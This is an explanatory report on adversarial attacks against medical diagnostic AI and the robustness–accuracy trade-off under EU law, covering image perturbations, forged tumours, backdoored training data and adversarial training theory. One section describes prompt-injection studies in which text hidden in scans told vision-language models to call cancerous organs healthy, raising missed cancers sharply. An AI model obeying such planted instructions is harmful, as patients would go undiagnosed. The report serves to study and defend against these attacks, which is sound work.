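# Adversarial robustness and diagnostic accuracy in medical-device AI under EU law

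## Diagnostic AI, its accuracy and adversarial examples

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a medical image or signal, such as a mammogram, a tissue slide or a heart trace, and estimates how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Most current systems for images are deep neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled examples which patterns go with which diagnosis. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to see, can make such a network give the wrong answer. Training a network to resist these changes often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. In medicine, that can mean missed disease or false alarms for patients whose images nobody has altered. EU law requires manufacturers to provide both accuracy and protection against manipulation.

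Vara MG, made by the Berlin company Vara, illustrates where such software fits into a clinic's work. It carries the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed its use at 12 German screening sites. A radiographer takes four X-ray pictures, two of each breast, and the scanner sends them to the clinic's digital image archive. The route from the archive to the model varies from place to place. When Google tested its own mammography system at two London screening services, a relay on the local network checked for new clinic lists, pulled the matching images, replaced the women's identities with pseudonyms and sent everything to a model in the cloud. According to Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic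 accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the model's reading was typically ready 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took about two days.

Vara's networks score each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). One network, tuned to miss as little as possible, tags about 60% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads those without help. The software raises an alert only if she finds nothing, then marks the region and prompts her to look again. Two radiologists read every examination, and they and their colleagues decide whom to call back. Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20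 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. A wrong score can therefore affect a patient through a false "normal" tag or a missing alert, and a radiologist may or may not catch either error.

### How to measure accuracy

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another CE-marked product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past examinations from a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers counted every score of 23 or more as a flag and left radiologists out of the simulation. Breast cancer was present in 130 of the women. Screening had found 115 of these cancers, and the other 15 were found within a year of an apparently clear result.

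| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 23 or more) | 109 | about 4,100 | about 4,210 |
| Not flagged | 21 | about 18,440 | about 18,460 |
| All women | 130 | 22,543 | 22,673 |

(The rounded counts follow from the published percentages.)

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 109 of 130, or 83.8%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 81.8%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, 82.8%. *Prevalence* is the share of the tested group who have the disease, here just under 6 women in 1,000.

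Low prevalence is the reason for averaging sensitivity and specificity instead of counting correct answers. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.4% of these women but would find no cancer. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for tossing a coin. Low prevalence also means that most alarms are false even when the software is decent. In this group, about one flagged woman in 39 had cancer. A percentage point of specificity here corresponds to about 225 women called back unnecessarily, while a point of sensitivity corresponds to one or two cancers. A claim that a safety measure reduces accuracy by "a few points" therefore needs to specify whether those are points of sensitivity or specificity.

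The score of 23 is the *decision threshold*, the cut-off for flagging a patient. Blum and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With a lower threshold, the software catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Researchers use the *AUC* to judge the scores independently of any one threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

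A device with a high AUC can still perform poorly in use. In the London trial, Google's system ranked images as well as it had on older data, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But the thresholds, which Google's team had set on data from around 2016, no longer worked well. In 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

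Sensitivity also depends on which cancers a study counts. On the older images, Kelly and colleagues put the same Google system's sensitivity at 54.1% when they included every cancer that appeared within 39 months, and at 91.3% when they included only those that screening had found at the time. The figure also depends on whether it describes the software alone or radiologists using it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, at the same specificity of 98.5%. Research on manipulated images almost always concerns the software alone.

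### Adversarial examples

All these figures assume that the image reaching the model is the one the scanner took. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual formal definition treats the alteration as the solution to a maximisation problem, an approach that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. In the notation that Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, use for medical images, it reads:

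$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel brightnesses, y is the correct diagnosis, f is the model, and θ is everything the model has learned. L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker looks for the list of changes δ, one for each pixel, that makes the loss as large as possible when added to the image. The only restriction is that no pixel may change by more than ε, the *perturbation budget*. A common choice is 4/255, which lets each pixel become at most four levels lighter or darker on a scale of 256 levels, about 1.6% of the range.

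Random noise of the same size is usually harmless because its changes push the model's answer in different directions, whereas an attacker's changes all push it the same way. An attacker with access to the model can calculate for every pixel whether lightening or darkening it would raise the loss, move each pixel a small step in that direction, trim any change that exceeds ε, and repeat. Mouton and colleagues repeated this 100 times per image when they built their altered training sets. The Google system accepts only mammograms of at least 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, so an attacker has at least six million pixel values to alter.

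The budget ε is an assumption about the attacker, and a real attacker may exceed it. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an image-generating network to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from others. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. A budget of four brightness levels would not cover those changes. A *threat model* is a full statement of who the attacker is, what they know and what they can change, and ε is one part of it.

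Two further measures follow from the definition. *Clean accuracy* is how often a model is right on ordinary inputs that nobody has manipulated. *Robust accuracy* is how often it is right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit:

$$\text{clean} = P\big[f(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{robust} = P\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

A model's robust accuracy can never be higher than its own clean accuracy, because the perturbation budget ε always allows the input to stay unchanged. The dispute about a trade-off is about whether, between two models, the one with higher robust accuracy has lower clean accuracy. Testers usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might have caused more errors, so the published figure is an upper bound, and it means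 little without the ε and the attack that produced it.

Clean accuracy gives no warning of how low robust accuracy may be. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained a small five-layer network and a large 50-layer one on chest X-rays in the ordinary way. On untouched images they were right 96.4% and 96.9% of the time, which is to say equally often. Under attack the small network still managed 88.4% and the large one 0.8%. (The researchers tried only two kinds of attack, so the 88.4% in particular may flatter the small network.)

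Mouton and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in medical imaging. Their ordinary network sorted images of tissue slides into nine classes with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but a standard battery of attacks with ε = 4/255 reduced that to practically zero. They then used *adversarial training*, which means training a model on images altered to fool it. Across their five sets of medical images, networks trained this way kept an accuracy of between 57% and 74% under the same attacks. But balanced accuracy on unaltered tissue slides fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The size of this loss varies considerably between kinds of image, and these were research networks working on images of 32 by 32 pixels, far from a clinical product.

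### Four things called robustness

People use "robustness" to mean much more than resistance to attackers. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed the technical literature and called the notion "ill-defined". Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found eight meanings across 274 healthcare papers, including tolerance of missing data and of wrongly labelled training examples. For a diagnostic device already on the market, four properties need separate names.

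*Resistance to deliberate manipulation* is what robust accuracy measures. It supposes an opponent who picks the worst change available.

*Tolerance of noise and faults* concerns accidental problems, such as a patient moving, a grainy picture or detail lost in compression. One can test for it by degrading images on purpose. In the study *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography examinations, with a different degree of blur for each reader, so that the researchers could compare people with networks. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, distinguishes robustness, such as coping with a slightly blurred mammogram, from recognising an input that the software should not process at all, such as an examination with a view missing. The second is a separate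 task with separate safeguards. The catalogue also treats adversarial examples as signs of weaknesses in a model that matter even if nobody attacks it.

*Stability under distribution shift* concerns differences between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Again, no attacker is involved, and each image may be of good quality. In the Swiss data, the median score was 10 for mammograms from Siemens scanners and 3 for those from Philips. With the common threshold of 23, the software detected 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens machines and 65.7% on the Philips ones. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images. The 65.7% is a rough figure because it is based on only 35 cancers. Conditions for such shifts are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found differences in processing software, settings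 and dose, but did not measure their effect on any AI.

There is no clear line between noise and distribution shift. Mouton and colleagues count blur, noise and compression as distribution shift when they affect a whole test set, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also links non-adversarial robustness with shift. Improving one property does not always worsen another. The adversarially trained network that lost 12 points on clean tissue slides scored 45.8% on artificially degraded ones, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary network, so a hospital with poor images might prefer it.

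*Conventional IT security* covers passwords, networks, software updates and access to the image archive. It determines whether an attacker can alter an image. What happens after that depends on the model's resistance to manipulation, so a well-secured system can still contain a fragile model. Unlike adversarial training, conventional security measures do not change the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

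The EU's AI Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, together with poisoned training data and breaches of confidentiality, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies is a separate requirement. Engineers divide the field differently, so an engineer and a lawyer may mean quite different things when they call a model "robust".

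In the EU, a manufacturer develops a diagnostic AI device and places it on the market, usually after a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess devices, has examined it. The AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026, calls the manufacturer the "provider". Hospitals and screening programmes buy the device, and clinicians use it on patients, who mostly have no say in which model reads their scan. All of these people need to know whether a device that is harder to fool must be less accurate at diagnosis, and whether the rules require devices to be harder to fool.

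## How diagnostic AI can be manipulated, and by whom

How much resistance a diagnostic device needs depends on who might try to fool it and what they could change. An attacker might alter the image or signal the model receives, the data it learns from, or the anatomy a scan appears to show. If the model also processes text, a few words placed in the image may be enough to fool it. Adversarial training, the defence that tends to reduce accuracy, targets small changes to the input and does little against the other attacks. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks that are now old, so their figures are of historical interest. The work on text in images is more recent.

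### Small changes to an image or signal

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They built each model by retraining the same standard 50-layer network on public data. On unaltered images, the models were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% accurate, respectively. When the researchers used full access to each model to calculate changes to the images too faint to see, accuracy fell to zero on all three tasks.

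A real attacker would rarely have the manufacturer's model, so the team also trained a stand-in network, used it to calculate the changes, and fed the altered images to the original model. Accuracy was 0.01% for retinal images, 15.1% for chest X-rays and 37.9% for skin images. The test favoured the attacker because the stand-in had the same architecture as its target. But Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that nearly all successful medical image models of the time were adaptations of a few public networks, which makes the architecture fairly easy to guess.

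They also designed a visible patch that works on any image and that somebody could stick to a camera lens. Even when designed on the stand-in, the patch pushed accuracy below 10% on all three tasks. Patches cut from real images that strongly suggested the wrong diagnosis left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%.

Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, used no stand-in. They broke each image down into components from coarse to fine and rebuilt it without the finest ones. One network's accuracy on chest X-rays fell to 54% when the rebuilt images scored 82 on a similarity scale where 100 means identical. This kind of attack closely resembles bad compression, so it tests tolerance of noise at least as much as resistance to an opponent.

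The usual attack leaves small square steps in an electrocardiogram (ECG) that no heart would produce, so Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, smoothed the changes by averaging each point with its neighbours. They attacked a 13-layer network that sorted short recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise with 88% accuracy. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 still showed the same class of rhythm. When they had to pick the altered recording out of a pair, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% without the smoothing and an expected 50% from guessing. The most dangerous error is labelling atrial fibrillation as normal, because a patient whose condition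 goes unnoticed may have a stroke.

All of these attacks changed a digital file. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes an attack on the physical signal, in which off-the-shelf hardware made an arrhythmia-detection network misclassify it. The target was a simple system the researchers had built. Still, protecting stored files would not stop someone who interferes with the measurement.

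### Tumours added and removed

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that altered CT scans of the lungs by cutting out a small cube, filling it in again with or without a nodule, and putting it back. The program used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to spot them.

Three radiologists then read 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The researchers had added cancers to 30 scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 alone. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. But they reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed the removed cancers in 81 of 90 readings. A model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017 reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and found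 none in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. (The paper describes the model as completely fooled, but its own results table shows the four it caught.)

Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only a little. On 20 further scans, they still accepted 60% or 70% of the added tumours as real (the paper gives both figures) and missed about nine in ten of the removals. The team also tried a cruder method, pasting ready-made tumours into ten scans. The one radiologist who checked them identified all ten as fake but also flagged three genuine scans.

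Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered mammograms. Their model missed 42 of 44 cancers after the cancerous tissue was removed, and raised a false alarm on 209 of 319 healthy images after such tissue was added. Five breast radiologists then looked for the fakes among 436 images, half of them altered, and found between 29% and 71% of them. Years of experience made no clear difference. The radiologists next viewed 100 real images side by side with the altered versions and were tested again on new images. Two improved, but one of them recognised only 49% of the genuine images as genuine, down from 65%. The least experienced radiologist found only 27% of the fakes, down from 44%.

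Unlike the invisible attacks, these change what the scan shows. If somebody erases a tumour from a scan and the model reports no tumour, the model has interpreted the altered image correctly. A network with perfect robust accuracy would give the same answer, so adversarial training does not protect the patient. A hospital needs a way to verify that the scan is the one the scanner took, such as a digital signature.

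### Poisoned training data

In *data poisoning*, the attacker slips manipulated examples into the data the manufacturer will use to train the model. The usual aim is to create a *backdoor*, so that the model works normally unless an image contains a particular mark, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a network that detects several diseases in chest X-rays, using a square of three by three pixels as the trigger. On images with this mark, the attack reached an AUC of up to 1.00, so the mark could almost completely determine the network's output. The attacker only had to contribute images and took no part in the training. Because a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary images, a manufacturer may not detect it by measuring accuracy on clean images.

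Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 earlier studies and estimated that an attacker needs 100 to 500 poisoned training examples, with success rates typically of 60% or more. They think success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so 250 images could be enough in a training set of a million. They pooled work on very different systems, including language models, so the range is only a rough guide for a mammography network. They argue more convincingly that radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators could poison training data without breaking into anything, because they add data as part of their jobs.

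Hospitals sometimes use *federated learning*, in which they train a model together by exchanging updates to it instead of pooling their patients' data. This lets any participant tamper with the shared model. *Secure yet fragile* (2026) found that a compromised participant could poison the model with a backdoor that worked on up to 99.93% of marked images in one medical dataset and 100% in another, when the system used the common method of averaging everyone's updates. A different method of combining updates blocked the attack completely on a third dataset but remained highly vulnerable on one of the first two, so it is too early to call either method safe.

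### Text that steers a vision-language model

A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and answers in text. It follows written instructions, and it may also follow instructions that someone has hidden in its input. Hiding instructions this way is called *prompt injection*.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They asked four models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to call the organ healthy. The instruction was in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. Over 594 attacks, the share of cancers that the models missed rose as follows:

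| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or pale lettering, which a busy doctor could easily overlook, worked about as well as large lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Pale lettering worked less well on the two Claude models. Every patient had cancer, so the study could only show that the text makes models miss disease.

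In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false captions on 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy and gave four models tasks such as finding polyps or a forgotten sponge. When the caption stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. On ten clips without any bleeding, a caption claiming bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Captions that appeared only briefly did less harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the marks on the video did not fit.

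All eight models were general-purpose products, and newer ones have since replaced them, so these percentages probably don't describe what a hospital could buy today. The attack matters because it is easy. An attacker needs no calculation or knowledge of the model, only a way to put words where the model will process them. Clusmann and colleagues give the examples of scans that arrive on a disc from an outside practice and a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer. The problem is limited to devices built on vision-language models, because a network that only turns a mammogram into a score doesn't follow instructions.

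### Medical images compared with photographs

A widely cited study by Ma and colleagues found that attacks on medical images succeed with smaller changes than attacks on ordinary photographs, but that the altered medical images are easier to detect. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises both results.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) hypothesises that small changes to an image can mislead diagnostic AI because a diagnosis often depends on fine texture and slight differences in brightness, which are easily disturbed. In the paper's experiment, a chest X-ray model's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.1% of the brightness range. The test used only 150 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about eight points either way. The paper also infers that devices may already be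 in danger in routine use, because compression and differences between scanners alter pixels by similar amounts. That doesn't follow, because accidental changes usually do far less harm than an attacker's changes of the same size.

Finlayson and colleagues gave practical reasons in their 2018 paper why diagnostic AI is vulnerable to attack. Radiographers position patients and set exposures in standard ways, so an attack doesn't have to work from odd angles or in changing light, as an attack on a road sign does. Experts also disagree about borderline cases. An attacker who alters only those is hard to catch, because nobody can show that the model's answer was wrong.

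Ma and colleagues attributed their detection result to where the changes fall, since a standard attack spreads them over the whole image, including large areas outside the lesion. Detectors may lose this advantage, because Li and colleagues located the lesion first, confined their changes to it, and reported better concealment than earlier methods. Good results against careless attackers do not show that a detector will withstand an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

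### Who would gain, and what access they need

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) discuss motives most fully in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a *Science* article that builds on the 2018 experiments. Mirsky and colleagues add darker possibilities. The scenarios in the table come from both teams and are all hypothetical.

| Who | What they would gain | What they would alter | Access they need |
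|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or clinic | Payment for an unnecessary procedure | Images that an insurer's model checks | Their own images |
| Company running a drug trial | A favourable result | Scans taken after treatment, if a model measures the tumours | The trial's own images |
| Insurer | Fewer expensive treatments | Images of mild disease | Images on their way to the model |
| Patient | A disability or life insurance payout | Their own scan, for instance by adding a fracture | A clinic's image archive |
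| Extortionist | A ransom for revealing which scans are false | A few scans among many | A break-in or an insider |
| Political opponent or saboteur | A candidate's withdrawal, or harm to a person or institution | The target's scan | A break-in or an insider |

The clinic and the trial company already hold the images and are authorised to handle them, so passwords and firewalls would not stop them. They also have a reason to prefer invisible changes to simpler cheating. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, but medical images often have features unique to the patient, so an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the photograph with earlier ones of the patient named in the claim. Faint adversarial changes leave those features intact.

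People almost certainly shape what they submit already. The *Science* article puts medical fraud at $250 billion a year and describes doctors who routinely bill for more expensive services than they provided. Some of the shaping is legal. An American society of hormone specialists advised its members to leave out a true diagnosis code for certain patients because insurers tend to refuse claims that contain it. Doctors may also have motives other than greed. One who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller might add whatever phrases get the prescription past an insurer's algorithm.

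But these scenarios work only if a model's output determines whether a payment is made or a drug is approved. The article's scenarios mostly reflect American insurance, where doctors earn a fee for each procedure. With screening software like Vara's, which only assists radiologists, it is hard to see what a clinic would earn by forging the scores. The incentive would be stronger if European insurers began to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying.

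An intruder who can overwrite scans in a hospital's archive can also delete them or lock them up for ransom, which takes less skill. Altering the anatomy shown in a scan makes sense for an attacker who wants a particular person to receive a false diagnosis, because doctors often treat patients based on a scan alone. Invisible changes are much less useful to an intruder. Zhou and colleagues observe that they leave the visible lesion where it was, so a radiologist who reads the image may well notice that the software's answer does not fit. Such changes are more useful if nobody looks at the image, or if the reader trusts the software too much.

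### Whether anyone has done it

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Later experiments by Clusmann and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues were simulations. In January 2026 Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight detailed poisoning scenarios, which they labelled projections, "not documented incidents". Mirsky's team came closest in this literature to attacking a working hospital when, with the hospital's permission, they intercepted the CT scan of a medical dummy in a test.

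That record and the gap between laboratory and clinic both support the view that the threat is mostly hypothetical. The researchers attacked models they had built or could query freely, mostly without a doctor involved, and a criminal has easier ways to make money from a hospital. The *Science* article also gives weight to the argument for waiting, which is that rules written too early may be built around the wrong threat model and slow down useful software.

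The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a good forgery leaves little trace unless scans carry a digital signature or similar check. The standard file format allows such signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive that used them. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would commonly take 6 to 12 months to discover, but this is a guess not based on actual cases.

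Access may also be easier to gain than it sounds. In the 2019 test, the team needed 30 seconds to install a small device between the scanner and the hospital network, and the scans passed through it unencrypted. The archive's supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption inside hospitals was "not common practice". A quick search also turned up 1,849 medical image servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Some hospitals will have improved since then, but Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware and similar attacks on healthcare escalated between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records each year. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports that in November 2025 an American coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations named poisoned models and adversarial attacks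 among the threats that AI devices need specific defences against. This is evidence of concern in the sector and of intrusions in general, but it doesn't show that anyone has altered a scan to mislead a model.

AI tools that automate break-ins make it easier for outsiders to manipulate scans, since getting into the network is the hard step for them. These tools make no difference to a clinic or trial company that already holds the images, and they make ordinary ransomware attacks easier too. A hospital worried about break-ins therefore has more reason to encrypt its network and digitally sign its scans than to ask for a model with higher robust accuracy. The case for such a model is strongest where people submit their own images, the model's output determines whether they get something they want, and no doctor checks the result.

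## Why resisting manipulation can lower accuracy

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a model harder to fool, but models trained this way tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers mostly agree on this but disagree about the cause. If fragile patterns in an image carry real diagnostic information, a model that ignores them must lose accuracy, whatever the training method. If the loss comes from too little data or poor training, better methods could remove it, and a manufacturer would have a reason to invest in them. Most of the debate concerns photographs of animals and vehicles, so its conclusions may not apply to medical scans.

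### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program shows the network a batch of labelled images, measures the loss, and adjusts the network's parameters θ slightly so that the loss falls. Adversarial training adds an attack before every adjustment. Mądry and colleagues wrote the two parts as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

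The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the worst change δ within the perturbation budget ε. The outer minimisation is the training itself, which adjusts θ to keep the average loss low even after the attack. One round has three steps:

1. The program takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It runs the pixel-by-pixel attack on each image, starting from a random point within the budget and often taking ten steps.
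3. It adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

The adjustment changes the model, so the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch. This typically makes the basic form of adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

The search in step 2 could miss the worst change. To check whether it does, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were very similar. This suggests that attacks of the same kind would rarely find anything much worse, although it doesn't rule out a few isolated exceptions.

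In adversarial training, a network must correctly classify each training image, as in ordinary training, and also every image within ε of it. The network's *decision boundary*, the dividing line between inputs that get different answers, must bend around all these neighbourhoods. Mądry and colleagues found that this requires considerably more capacity than classifying unaltered images, so some of the lost accuracy may come from using a network that is too small.

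### Two kinds of error, and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

*Natural error* is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. *Boundary error* is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained by Mądry's method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error 40.3%, which add up to a robust error of 53.0%.

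A trade-off exists only if reducing one part of the equation increases the other. The equation alone doesn't imply this, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme case where it does happen. Strips of width ε along a line alternate between "healthy" and "diseased". A model that labels every strip correctly is always right on unaltered inputs, but every point lies within ε of the wrong kind of strip, so the attacker always succeeds. A model that labels everything "diseased" is right half the time, with or without an attack, so it has higher robust accuracy despite having no diagnostic value.

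Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. Mouton and colleagues used it for the medical networks that became less accurate on tissue slides, and their paper writes the loss as:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \ell_{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta^{*})\big)$$

The first term, the *cross-entropy*, is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer for the unaltered image. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much the model's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original, regardless of which answer is correct. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this difference, so β = 0 is ordinary training.

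Zhang and colleagues varied β for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and increased robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and increased robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to tell apart.

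The robust accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that a re-examination of more than 50 defended models with stronger attacks found many of the original figures were over ten points too high. It also cites evidence that TRADES can cause *gradient masking* under some settings. This means the network's gradients point a pixel-by-pixel attack in the wrong direction, so the attack fails even though harmful changes exist.

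### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an example to show how the loss of accuracy could be unavoidable. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, coded +1, and half don't, coded −1. A model receives one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. The strong feature, which might represent a visible mass, is either +1 or −1 and matches the patient's true class 90% of the time. Each weak feature, which might represent a slight difference in texture, is a noisy number with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.2 for patients with the disease and −0.2 for those without it.

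A single weak feature has the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging a hundred independent features like this keeps the mean at 0.2 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is then two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.4 towards the wrong class, the mean of the average can become −0.2, and its sign is then right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign because its value starts at +1 or −1.

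| What the model uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature alone | 90% | 90% |
| Best possible combination for unaltered patients | 98.8% | 6.7% |

The model in the last row weights all the evidence perfectly, but the attacker still defeats it. More training data wouldn't help, because it already has the exact probabilities.

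Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for this setting. Let p be how often the strong feature is right, and let the attacker's budget be at least twice the mean of the weak features. Then for every possible model:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

With p = 0.9, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) is at most 9 times the clean error. A model with 99% clean accuracy has a clean error of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 9%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 45%. A model can reach 90% robust accuracy only if its clean accuracy is no higher than 90%.

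The factor comes from the 10% of patients whose strong feature is wrong. To diagnose them correctly, a model must rely on the weak features rather than the strong one. But an attack makes the other 90% indistinguishable from them, although their strong feature is correct and their weak ones are misleading. A model that does well on the 10% therefore misdiagnoses the other 90% when they are attacked.

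The attacker's changes can be tiny when there are many weak features, and a mammogram has millions of pixels. With a million weak features of mean 0.002, averaging is again right 97.7% of the time, but the attacker needs to shift each one by only 0.004.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the size of the attacker's budget. If the attacker in the original example could shift each feature by only 0.05, a classifier that averages the weak features would be right 93.3% of the time under attack. This is more accurate than using the strong feature, with or without an attacker, so the two goals would no longer conflict.

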